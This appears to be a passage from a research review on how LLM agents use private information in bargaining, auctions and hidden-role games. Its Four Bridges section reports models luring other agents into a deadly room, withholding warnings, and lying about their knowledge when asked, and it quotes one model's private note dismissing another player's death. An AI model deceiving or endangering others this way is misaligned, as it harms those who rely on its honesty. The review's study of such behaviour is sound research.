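Two-message bargaining is an ultimatum game. In theory, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value should ask for (*c* + 100)/2, halfway between its cost and the highest possible value. Learning that a profitable price exists shouldn't change this, because it only rules out buyers who would have refused anyway. When a deal goes through at this price, the seller gets an average of ln 2, or about 69%, of the surplus over random draws. A seller who knows the buyer's value should ask for almost all of the surplus.

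GPT-5.1's results were close to the theoretical predictions. Among completed deals, its sellers received 68.8% of the surplus under coarse disclosure when they moved first, and 97.3% under full disclosure. When the buyer moved first, the seller's share fell from 27.4% under coarse disclosure to 0.4% under full disclosure, compared with predictions of about 31% and nearly zero. The agreement is partly luck, because Erdogan and colleagues used only some of their random draws of costs and values. They discarded the pairs that allowed no profitable trade, then kept 15 of the rest, with equal numbers of small, medium and large surpluses.

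A proposer with exact information can also judge how much it can demand without losing the deal. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3% under full disclosure, while the average evenness score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

Longer negotiations were usually more even. With two messages and full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored 0.06, or a split of about 98–2. With six messages, they scored 0.83, or about 71–29. In the longer game, GPT-5.1's sellers received 74.5% when they moved first and 32.6% when they moved second. Grok 4.7's deals remained much more lopsided, with sellers receiving 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second.

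Erdogan and colleagues describe this as an advantage of moving first, but it could equally be an advantage of making the last offer. Their limits are two, four and six messages, so the agent who sends the first message also makes the final offer, in the second-to-last message. An agent interested only in money could reject every earlier offer and then demand almost the whole surplus, so theory predicts a lopsided split at all three limits. Grok 4.7 behaved roughly this way, while most of the others moved away from the prediction as the conversation got longer. A limit of three or five messages would distinguish the two explanations, because the second mover would make the last offer.

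There is some evidence that GPT-5.1 exploited the deadline. In six-message games under full disclosure, it made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than in its previous offer. Under coarse disclosure, it made a fifth-message offer in only 5 negotiations and raised its demand in 2 of them. Erdogan and colleagues caution that disclosure also affects which negotiations reach a fifth message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

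### Auctions where both sides ask for too much

Full disclosure reduced realized gains the most in the auctions. They fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum for Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7. Of the ten models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash had no loss. Sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine, so many pairs that could have traded profitably did not.

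Candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model, but it is a weak measure of their skill. In the auction, it measures what the pairs would have gained if every profitable pair had traded. If all buyers cut their bids by the same amount, the ranking of bids and the resulting pairs don't change, so candidate quality stays the same even if nobody trades.

Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and is worth 70 to the buyer, and each knows the other's figure. A seller that considers only that the buyer can pay 70 might ask for 65, and a buyer that considers only that the seller can accept 20 might bid 25. They would then fail to trade, although any price between 20 and 70 would benefit both. A seller that expected an informed buyer to bid low should have lowered its ask to meet the bid, but the models acting as sellers raised theirs. The simplest explanation is that each side reacted to its own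 new information and gave too little weight to the other side having new information too. But these auctions have many equilibria, so agents that did consider each other's knowledge could still have failed to agree on a price.

### Whose information changed

Comparing coarse with full disclosure can't show whether a model is responding to what other parties know, because full disclosure gives both sides more information at once. When an auction seller raises its ask, it may be responding to what it has learned about the buyers or to what the buyers have learned about it. The full-disclosure auction prompt mentions both changes by stating that everyone sees the exact figures.

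In bargaining and resource trade, the prompts never state what the other side knows. An agent's opening offer under full disclosure can therefore reflect only its own new information and its assumptions about its opponent. Later offers also respond to the behavior of a better-informed opponent.

Erdogan and colleagues tested one-sided disclosure in an appendix. In bargaining, the informed agent received both figures, while the other received only its own figure and the general range. When there were two messages and the seller moved first, informing only the seller increased the seller's average gain in all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure. When the buyer moved first, doing so left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. This fits the theory well, because a seller who can only accept or reject has little use for the buyer's value.

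The uninformed bargainers received the same initial prompt as in the least-disclosure condition, and nobody told them that the other side knew more. The bargaining test therefore measures how much information helps the side that has it, but can't show whether bargainers respond to what the other side knows.

The auction version comes closer. All agents received the rankings, and either the buyers or the sellers also received the exact figures. Just before this information, every prompt stated that everyone knew which side had the exact figures. The side with the exact figures still benefited. Across 15 markets and four models, sellers' share of the gains rose when only they had the figures and fell when only buyers did.

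This design also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make. When only sellers are informed, the buyers' prompts differ from the coarse-disclosure prompts only by that one sentence, so any change in the buyers' bids would be a response to what the sellers know or to the sentence's wording. A buyer who expects higher asks should bid somewhat more. Erdogan and colleagues report only total gains and sellers' shares for this test, but they have released their code and data, so other researchers could check the bids.

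The informed side's prompts are less useful. As printed, they state that only one side sees the exact figures, then present those figures with the words "Everyone also sees the exact endpoints." An informed seller could reasonably conclude either that the buyers know its cost or that they don't.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The reported confidence intervals cover variation across markets but not across repeated answers to the same prompt, and the main experiments use one prompt template per market. GPT-5.1's shares of 68.8% and 97.3% come from at most 15 negotiations each. The difference between them is probably too large to be noise, but the fall in Sonnet 5's auction gains from 93.6% to 92.0% could be noise.

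Some results also include plain mistakes. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 bargaining games, and in 11 of them its written explanation recommended refusing. The decision and explanation may disagree because the required answer format puts the decision first. None of these mistakes happened under full disclosure, so part of Sonnet 5's improvement there may come from making fewer errors.

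### Do the rules explain who benefits?

These results have to be reconciled with the experiments in which informed agents did badly. In the car negotiation of Cosentino and colleagues, for example, the buyer did better whenever either side was given information. When only the seller learned the buyer's priorities, the seller's result got worse.

| Experiment | How agents make offers | What the informed side learns | Result for the informed side |
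|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Both name a price at once, for up to six rounds | The other's exact limit | Smaller share for buyers and sellers |
| Car purchase, Cosentino and colleagues | Over several turns, covering ten terms | A ranking of the other's priorities | Better for buyers, worse for sellers |
| Two-message bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues | One offer and one reply | Both exact figures | Sellers gain if they make the offer, but rarely if they reply |
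| Double auction, Erdogan and colleagues | All name a price at once, for one round | All exact figures | Larger share for buyers and sellers |

An obvious explanation is that information helps its holder when the holder can make a final offer. The bargaining results support this, since an informed seller gained when it made the only offer and usually didn't otherwise. The number of messages matters too. An uninformed seller that asks for too much in a two-message game loses the sale, but in the grocery game it can start at the top of its range and lower its price over six rounds without losing anything by the delay.

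But final offers can't fully explain the results, because the double auction has none. Its agents name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint, as in a round of the grocery game, yet the informed side's share rose. This may be because the auction has only one round, so agents can't be drawn towards the other side's opening price. The auction also differs in having competing buyers and sellers, and in giving its uninformed side rankings instead of a range.

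The difference isn't due to newer models either. GPT-5.1 exploited what it knew in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, while its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did worse when informed in the grocery game. The goal stated in the prompt is a more plausible alternative explanation. Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents to maximize their own payoff and that they would get no reward for fairness or agreement. The grocery prompt has no such instruction.

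Imprecise information could explain the result of the car negotiation. A ranking tells a seller which terms the buyer cares about but not how much the buyer would give up for them, so it is more useful for finding a deal that suits both sides than for extracting concessions. Combined utility in that experiment rose slightly, from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were. Imprecision doesn't explain the grocery result, though, because informed agents there knew the exact limit.

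The rules probably account for part of the disagreement, but no one has varied them while holding the rest constant. A direct test would use the same model, groceries, prices and goal in both a two-message game and a game of six simultaneous rounds. If the rules are responsible, an informed seller should gain from its knowledge in the two-message game, where it makes the only offer, and lose from it in the six-round game. Repeating both games with and without the instruction to maximize earnings would show how much the goal contributes.

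### Agents in working and simulated marketplaces

In Project Deal, copies of Claude traded employees' real belongings in an office marketplace with far looser rules. Anthropic reports that the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the run whose deals people carried out. It also ran three parallel versions. Two of the four runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

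For the same item, sellers represented by Opus, the better model, earned $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, when the median price was only $12. Participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

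Every agent had private information from its owner's interview, but Anthropic varied the model, not who knew what. In one exchange, a buyer's agent said in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. To test whether disclosing the budget raised the asking price, Anthropic would have needed a version in which the same buyer kept it private.

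In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents order from agents representing restaurants or contractors. Customers' agents don't initially know which businesses can meet their requests or at what price, and businesses' agents don't know customers' budgets or preferences. The researchers varied the quality of the search tool, the number of search results, the order of businesses and attempts at manipulation.

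*Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the project, reports that total consumer benefit with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600 as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. With models that could complete purchases, customers' agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses may therefore compete on speed instead of price or quality. Their test of position in the search results used three identical businesses. If the proposal test also used identical businesses, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and agents might wait longer when offers differ.

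Better search changes the customer's agent's own knowledge and also makes its task easier, since in one condition the agent starts with the three best matches. Businesses never knew customers' budgets in any condition, so no comparison shows how either side would respond if they did. The simulation could test this by giving some businesses the customer's budget and telling only some of the affected customers' agents that it had been shared. Comparing the first messages that the told and untold agents send to those businesses would measure the response to being told, before any business could use the budget.

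## What informed models tell the others

A secret is easier to keep when nobody else knows it exists. In Four Bridges, the death-room game, Casey and colleagues varied whether the other players knew that one of them held a secret, and told the secret's holder whether they knew. Few other experiments both change what other parties know and tell the tested model about the change.

### Four rooms and one secret

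The four agents play in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. They can chat for 35 seconds, then both chat and vote for a room for another 35. Votes are final, and everyone sees them immediately. An agent scores +2 alone in a food room, +1 in a pair, 0 in a larger group, and −1 in the death room or if it never votes. Each agent is prompted to maximize its own score. The informed agent receives a private message naming the death room, and its prompt states that the others don't know it has this information. Nothing in the prompt instructs it to deceive anyone.

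The informed agent does have some reason to keep quiet, though. If it does and the four agents spread out, one to each room, it scores 2 and one of the others scores −1. If it reveals the death room and everyone avoids it, the four have to fit into three food rooms. At best, two are alone and two share, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, or 1.5 each on average. Silence therefore gains the informed agent about half a point and lowers the other three's combined score by 1.5 points. But an informed agent can reveal the secret and still get 2 if it claims a food room for itself.

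The eight models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each condition had 392 runs, each with four different models. Every model was the informed agent in 49 of them and faced each of the others equally often, so differences between models don't come from easier or harder opponents.

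### Lying, misleading and withholding

Lying means stating something one believes to be false. Misleading means giving a false impression, which a true statement can do. For example, a rice seller misleads a buyer by mentioning that a customer once paid $1.90 without adding that the other fifty paid $1.40. Withholding means leaving out something the other side would want to know. Bargainers routinely withhold their reservation prices, and their opponents expect it.

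Casey and colleagues sorted the informed agent's conduct into eight categories. The last column gives the number of runs in the baseline condition.

| Category | What the informed agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Named the death room | 43 |
| Hinted | Called the room risky without identifying it as the death room | 24 |
| Redirected | Steered others away from the room without giving a reason | 13 |
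| Lured | Proposed the death room to another agent | 159 |
| Withheld | Kept silent, or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there | 122 |
| Bluffed | Offered to take the death room, then voted for another | 3 |
| Misled | Made a false statement about a room or about its own knowledge | 1 |
| Mixed | Combined honest and deceptive acts | 27 |

They counted Lured, Withheld, Bluffed and Misled as deceptive, which makes 285 runs, or 73%. This definition is broad, because even an agent that never mentions the death room counts as deceptive. Without the Withheld runs, the figure is 42%. The label "Misled" is confusing, since it covers what most people would call lying, while messages that mislead without lying mostly fall under "Lured". In one baseline run, for example, Opus proposed that the four agents take one room each, claimed West for itself and suggested the death room for another player.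 It wrote in its private notes that whoever took that room would die, "but that's not my problem." The printed message contains no false statement, but it presents the plan as equally good for everyone.

Outright lies seem to have been rare in the baseline, though there may have been some outside the single run classed as Misled. In a printed run from another condition, Fable named the wrong room as the death room, but the run still counted as Lured because Fable had also steered another agent towards the real one.

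Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which did not play the game, labeled what each message proposed, claimed or warned about. They weren't told who was informed, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined each judge's labels with the record of the game to assign a category, and the majority decided the final category. The three judges agreed on 346 of the 392 baseline runs. Three people who classified 24 of the runs by hand matched the result 85% of the time on average. This procedure is more careful than using a single judge, as was done to score honesty in the grocery negotiations, although 24 runs is a small sample for the human check.

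Deception rates in the baseline ranged from 6% for Terra to 100% for Fable, Opus and Grok. Fable and Opus deceived mostly by luring, and Grok mostly by withholding (34 of its 49 runs). More capable models weren't more honest. Sonnet, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate among them at 59%, and Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, had the highest rate in that group at 90%.

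### Telling everyone that someone knows

In a second condition, called Aware, the uninformed agents' prompt included one more sentence: "One of the agents knows which room is the death room." The informed agent's prompt had stated that the others didn't know it was informed. It now stated that they knew someone had the information, but not who.

Casey and colleagues describe this as making it common knowledge that someone is informed. The prompts do not quite achieve that, because no uninformed agent reads that the other players have received the same news. But the informed agent does read what the others know, which is what is needed to test its response.

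| Informed model | Deceptive runs, baseline | Deceptive runs, Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Still high |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | Much lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | Much lower |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Still high |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 1% |

Where this section describes rates in words, the paper shows them only in a chart. The 1% for GLM must be a mistake, since one run in 49 would be 2%. The paper counts six of the eight models as showing a sharp drop in deception, but one of them, Terra, went only from three deceptive runs to none, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a real drop comes from the other five.

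Grok also changed its conduct, although its deception rate stayed high. It mostly withheld the information in the baseline, but lied in at least 28 of its 49 runs in the Aware condition. Across all models, Misled runs rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when another player asked. Agents may have lied more because staying silent was no longer enough once other players suspected a secret and asked about it directly.

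Mixed runs count as neither honest nor deceptive, so a lower deception rate doesn't mean that the remaining runs were all honest. Only 229 of the 392 Aware runs counted as honest, and 98 of those came from Sol and Terra, which named the death room every time. Even if the other 131 all came from Opus, Sonnet, Luna and GLM, and none from Fable or Grok, those four models were still deceptive at some point in at least 65 of their 196 runs, or about a third. In one printed example, Luna announced that it didn't have the clue, then in its next message admitted that it did and named the room to avoid.

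In a third condition, called Lethal, the informed agent read that anyone who entered the death room would be permanently eliminated. The other agents' prompts did not change. Opus's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, and every other model's rate stayed within ten percentage points of its baseline.

### What could explain the change

An informed agent that thinks strategically has good reason to behave differently in the Aware condition. It can expect the others to ask questions and to be suspicious of anyone who proposes a plan without mentioning the danger. It can also expect them to take a warning seriously, so it can use what it knows to bargain. In one Aware run, Opus first wrote in its notes that it shouldn't reveal the information. It later revealed it, explaining that it did so "to build trust and lock my claim on" a food room.

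The added words might instead have made the models more honest for reasons unrelated to what the others would do. Two such reasons, extra text about the room and greater concern for the victims, are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The Lethal condition added a sentence about the death room to the informed agent's prompt and made the harm to others more vivid, but it hardly changed how seven of the models behaved.

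However, the Lethal sentence didn't mention who knew what, so it can't rule out that the Aware wording made honesty more salient. Grok's increase in lying is evidence against this, since a reminder about honesty shouldn't make a model lie more. The explanation remains possible for Sol, which went from 90% deception to none.

Fear of being found out is harder to separate from strategy. The game ends after one vote and has no penalty for deception, so exposure matters only if it changes how the others vote. An agent is responding strategically if it tells the truth because it expects the others to reject its plan or crowd into its room. But it could also tell the truth without any strategy, because it has learned to behave well whenever a text mentions that people suspect something. Either kind of agent would disclose more often in the Aware condition, so deception rates are not enough to distinguish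 them.

The Aware wording also makes the informed agent's knowledge less secret. In the baseline, the agent reads that its knowledge is secret, and some models seem to have taken this as a rule. Sonnet, for example, wrote in its notes that revealing what it knew could be "risky/against rules". A model that kept quiet in the baseline out of obedience may therefore have been more willing to share what it knew under the Aware wording.

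Casey and colleagues favor the explanation that the other agents asked more questions. They report that in the transcripts the uninformed agents appeared to press the informed one to identify itself, and they suggest that this pressure was a major cause of the change. The 39 denials fit this explanation well. If they are right, many of the models were reacting to what the others wrote, as a seller does when a better-informed buyer starts to bargain harder. That would be a sensible reaction, but it wouldn't show that the models had worked out in advance what the others' knowledge meant for them.

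The existing data could partly settle this. Every agent writes its first message before seeing anyone else's, so other agents' questions can't explain a difference between first messages in the two conditions. Casey and colleagues plan to release the logs, which would let others check whether Sol disclosed what it knew in its first message.

New runs could test the two edits separately. If only the informed agent's prompt changed, the others would have no new reason to ask questions, and any drop in deception would come from what the informed agent had read. If only the others' prompts changed, any drop would come from their behavior. Scripted opponents would separate these effects more cleanly. Three programs could post the same messages in both conditions, and the comparison could be run once with a script that has no questions and once with a script in which one program asks whether anyone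 knows the death room.

As a placebo, the informed agent could read that the others know someone's list of rooms is in alphabetical order, but not whose. Like the Aware sentence, this mentions that the others know something about an unnamed player, but it gives nobody a reason to ask about the death room. The experiment also needs a second set of wordings, because all 49 runs per model use the same sentence. To rule out a learned habit of confessing to people who suspect something, an experimenter would also need a version in which the others' suspicion can't affect the informed agent's score, for instance because they have already voted.

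The paper doesn't report the informed agent's score in the Aware condition, so it is unclear whether disclosing helped the agent achieve its goal. In the baseline, honesty did little harm. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of runs, with little variation between categories, partly because the others often ignored its warnings.

In a separate set of games, Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, played the informed agent against three copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Casey and colleagues made Qwen more honest through steering, which means pushing a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. At the strongest setting, deception fell from 86% to 0%, and none of the Gemma agents entered the death room. But Qwen's average score fell from 1.80 to 1.27, and it was alone in a food room in only 27% of runs, down from 80%. Part of the loss may have occurred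 because the Gemma agents could act on a warning before Qwen had secured a room. Still, Sol may have lowered its own score by disclosing every time, and Grok may have protected its score by lying. Fable explained one denial by saying that it expected the others to spread out, leaving it alone in a safe room.

### When the others believe a warning

The uninformed agents changed their behavior as well. In the baseline, at least one of them entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent had named it. They had some reason to doubt the warnings, because their prompts stated that nobody could identify the room from the outside. A warning therefore looked like an attempt to keep a food room free. A Gemma agent in the separate set of games gave this reason for rejecting a true warning and kept its plan to enter the death room. Among frontier-model agents that received a warning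 in an honest baseline run, 44% of those that voiced doubts entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest.

In the Aware condition, an uninformed agent entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 honest runs. The partial change in speakers can't explain much of the fall from the baseline, because Terra gave 38 of the 43 explicit disclosures in the baseline and disclosed in all 49 of its Aware runs, against the same mix of opponents.

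This is probably the best evidence in the experiment that models take account of what another party knows. A message is worth considering only if its sender might know something, and the uninformed agents treated messages very differently depending on whether that was the case. However, the informed agents may also have warned more clearly or more often in the Aware condition, so fixed, scripted warnings would make a better test. Believing a message could also be a mistake. When Fable named a false death room, an agent that trusted it would have avoided a safe room and been more likely to end up in the deadly one.

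### Sharing a secret in front of an opponent

An informed agent in Four Bridges can keep its secret by not writing about it. Keeping a secret is harder when an agent has to show its allies that it knows something while an opponent is listening. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tested this situation with a board game called The Chameleon.

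Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them learn which word is the secret one, but not who the other two are. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't learn it. Each player in turn gives a single word related to the secret, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they pick the right one, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret word and wins if the guess is correct. The informed players therefore win only if they catch the chameleon without revealing the word to it.

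In one printed game, the list contained historical periods and the secret was the industrial revolution. The players said "Factory", "Steam", "Textiles" and "Coal". Each word shows that its speaker could know the secret, but "Factory" alone rules out the Bronze Age, the Renaissance and most of the other periods.

A very simple strategy provides a benchmark. Suppose the informed players say something unrelated to the secret and all vote for whoever spoke first. The chameleon spoke first in a quarter of games, and its guess is then wrong 15 times out of 16, so the informed players win with probability

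1/4 × 15/16 ≈ 23%

The benchmark depends only on the players revealing no information. They don't need to agree on whom to accuse, because voting at random would catch the chameleon just as often.

Karabag and colleagues proved that players who use a fixed way of choosing words do badly if their words reveal too little or too much about the secret. If the words are nearly the same whatever the secret is, the players can't tell the chameleon from an ally, and their chance of winning stays close to one divided by the number of players. If the words differ clearly from one secret to another, the chameleon can work out the secret, and the other players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as players are added.

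They also describe a better strategy that gives the secret away gradually. With four players and 15 words, the first player names a group of 12 words that includes the secret, the second cuts the group to 9, the third to 6 and the last to 3. The chameleon must also cut three words on its turn, without knowing the secret. If it cuts the secret, the others immediately recognize it as the chameleon, and it can only guess among the three words it removed. If it doesn't, they all vote for the first player. By their formula, this strategy wins at least a third of games. The players must agree on the scheme beforehand and name groups of words instead of single ones, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not what a model should achieve in the actual game.

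The models fell far short of even the simple benchmark. The table shows the results when GPT-5 was the chameleon and the informed players were three copies of another model or of GPT-5 itself.

| Informed players | Games won | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 45% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 35% | 83% |
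| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 23% | 91% |

GPT-5 was the best at spotting the chameleon but never won, because the chameleon always guessed the word. These models are old by now. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and GPT-5, the newest, dates from August 2025. GPT-5 also ran at low reasoning effort, so the results can't be carried over to the models that played Four Bridges.

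Most of the leak came from the first word. When GPT-4.1 saw only the first informed player's word, it guessed the secret about 85% of the time, and seeing all three words raised this to about 95%. Guessing the secret didn't require a capable model. Karabag and colleagues counted how often each of GPT-4o's words appeared on web pages together with each possible secret, and with these counts they could pick the right secret from a single word about 40% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

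Later players' words revealed less on their own, and the paper suggests this may be because models notice they are giving information away and become more careful. But later players could see the earlier words, and may simply have had to choose less obvious ones to avoid repeating them.

Instructing Llama to be as cryptic as possible only raised its win rate from 6% to 7%. A caught chameleon running on the same model guessed the secret word 68% of the time instead of 86%, but Llama also caught the chameleon half as often. Steering Llama's activations towards concealment lowered the chameleon's correct guesses to 48% and raised the win rate to 11%. For the secret "Burger King", the unsteered players had said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty", while the steered ones said "Sandwich", "Fries" and "Vessel". The win rate was still less than half of the benchmark, because Llama's vaguer words made its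 allies harder to recognize.

The game requires players to consider two audiences with different knowledge, but the experiment never varies that knowledge. In every game, exactly one player lacks the secret and everyone has seen the list. The leaks show that the models were bad at concealing the secret, but they don't establish that the models ignored what the chameleon knew. The models may have tried to be vague and underestimated how much a single word reveals. To test whether they considered the chameleon's knowledge, an experimenter could tell the informed players in half of the games that the chameleon hasn't seen the list of 16 words. "Factory" would then be a much safer clue, and players who did consider it would use obvious words more often in those games than in the others.

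## Beliefs, reasoning traces and internal representations

A bad clue in the game The Chameleon could mean that the model overlooked the chameleon or misjudged the word. A bad price in a negotiation is also ambiguous. If a model buying rice reads that the seller knows its price limit and then makes a poor offer, it may have missed that fact, failed to infer that the seller will now hold out for more, or inferred this and made a poor offer anyway.

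To find where a model's strategic reasoning fails, researchers study what the model does between reading the prompt and making its move. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces often mention what the opponent wants or will do. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also inspect its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

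### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues used traces to study their car negotiations. Buyer and seller had to agree on a price, a delivery date, a down payment, an allowance for the buyer's old car, and six other terms such as the model and the warranty. Each agent had its own random weights for the terms. An agent's utility ran from 0 for walking away to 1 for its ideal contract. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model that writes a trace before each message. An informed agent also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

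| Who received the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller alone raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. As printed, the buyer's prompt was the same whether or not the seller had the list, so the seller's knowledge was secret. By Neyman's result, secret knowledge can't hurt its holder in equilibrium.

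The seller's loss is less certain than the buyer's gain. Judging by the reported standard errors, the gain is more than three times its uncertainty, while the loss is less than twice its uncertainty. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016, a loss that could easily be noise.

The averages also appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, the Qwen buyer gets 0.719 × 0.78 ≈ 0.56 against an informed seller and 0.650 × 0.87 ≈ 0.57 against an uninformed one. Its gain therefore disappears, while the seller drops from about 0.39 to 0.31. The extra failures may be due to chance, since a second run of the condition in which neither side had the list produced only 5% failures. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rates were almost equal, and the buyer still gains after the correction. Sellers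 did not benefit from the list under either way of counting.

Along with the list of the other side's priorities, informed agents read four lines of advice on using it, including to offer the other side just enough to accept and keep the rest. This advice makes the sellers' failure more striking, but it also means that the informed and uninformed prompts differ in more than information. The list's wording could also have hurt sellers directly. It phrases the buyer's wishes as commands, such as "decrease price", with a note that this raises the buyer's utility. The seller's own priorities appear in the same format, and the seller rereads the buyer's list at every turn, just before it writes, so a model that reacts to wording might partly obey the buyer's commands. Informed Qwen buyers read the opposite command, "increase price", and did no worse, which counts against this explanation. Rewriting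 the items as "the buyer prefers a lower price" would test it.

### From stated beliefs to offers

One possible explanation is that the sellers never understood what the buyer wanted. To check this, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each reasoning trace and extract claims about the other side, such as "the buyer wants a lower price". A claim counted as correct if it named one of the five terms the other side weighted most heavily and got the direction of the preference right. For informed agents, cumulative accuracy exceeded roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though it rose more slowly for sellers than for buyers. One informed buyer wrote on its first turn that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, but cared little about the down payment and trade-in, so the buyer could push on those.

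This is good evidence that information from the list appeared in the agents' reasoning, but weaker evidence of skill at modelling an opponent, because an informed agent could score well by copying from its prompt. Uninformed agents also scored above chance, but some of their success required no inference from the conversation, since every buyer in the experiment prefers a lower price.

The next measure, the concession, is how far a revised offer moves towards what the trace claims the other side wants. For each term *f* that the trace mentions, let *d* be +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. Let Δ be the change in the agent's own offer, as a fraction of that term's allowed range. Then

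concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms mentioned

The agent's own gain is the average change in its *K* most important terms, counted as positive when the change goes the way the agent prefers:

own gain = (1/*K*) × sum of (preferred direction × Δ)

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, a low trade-in allowance and late delivery, so *K* = 3. In its trace, the seller notes that the buyer wants a lower price and a higher allowance. The seller's price can vary by $30,000 and its allowance by $10,000. The seller cuts its price from $40,000 to $37,000, a change of −0.1 as a fraction of the price range, and raises the allowance from $4,000 to $6,000, a change of +0.2 as a fraction of the allowance range. Delivery stays the same.

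concession = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

own gain = (−0.1 − 0.2 + 0)/3 = −0.1

The seller has given the buyer two things it wanted and taken nothing in return. If the seller had instead cut the price by the same amount, left the allowance alone and moved delivery back by 16 of the 53 days in its range, the concession would be 0.1 and the seller's gain would be about (−0.1 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.07. Cosentino and colleagues count a concession paired with a gain as strategic.

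In the experiment, agents' own gain was typically near zero or negative when they made concessions. When only one side was informed, it got the least in return for its concessions. Qwen's sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. A list of the buyer's priorities therefore gave sellers a better guide to what to concede. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were accommodating too, so only the sellers behaved similarly in both models.

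Own gain is a rough measure. It counts the top terms equally, so it scores the second revision as a gain even for a seller with weights of 0.30 on price and 0.05 on delivery, who would lose by it (−0.1 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = −0.015). It also covers only the agent's own revision. An agent that concedes now and gets something back in the other side's next offer has made a good trade but scores below zero. Some negative scores are normal when two sides start far apart and converge.

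The final contracts are more convincing evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Their prices were within $1,000, on average, of those in deals where the buyer gave way.

In 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and bore little relation to the weight either side placed on price. This resembles the influence of opening offers in the grocery negotiations. But nobody assigned the first price at random, so whatever led an agent to open high may also have led it to settle high. Scripting the first offer would test whether the opening price itself affects the final price. The weak relation to the weights is also less surprising because the printed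 prompts sort an agent's own priorities into tiers without giving the weights.

### A required trade plan

If agents know what the other side wants but forget to ask for something in return, a reminder might be enough to make them ask. Cosentino and colleagues made both agents fill in a template before every offer, with a term to concede, a term to demand, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

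The plan didn't help. Among informed Qwen agents, it raised failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The seller's average utility rose from 0.440 to 0.463 and the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696, both small changes relative to their uncertainty. Cosentino and colleagues also measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Information alone had reduced this distance from 0.084 to 0.053, and adding the plan left it about the same, at 0.058.

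One printed exchange suggests why the template failed. The buyer planned to concede on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to add accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but the seller's undoes the buyer's, and neither plan covers more than the current turn. The template doesn't require them to, so its failure doesn't rule out that a plan covering several turns would work.

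### Does the trace drive the choice?

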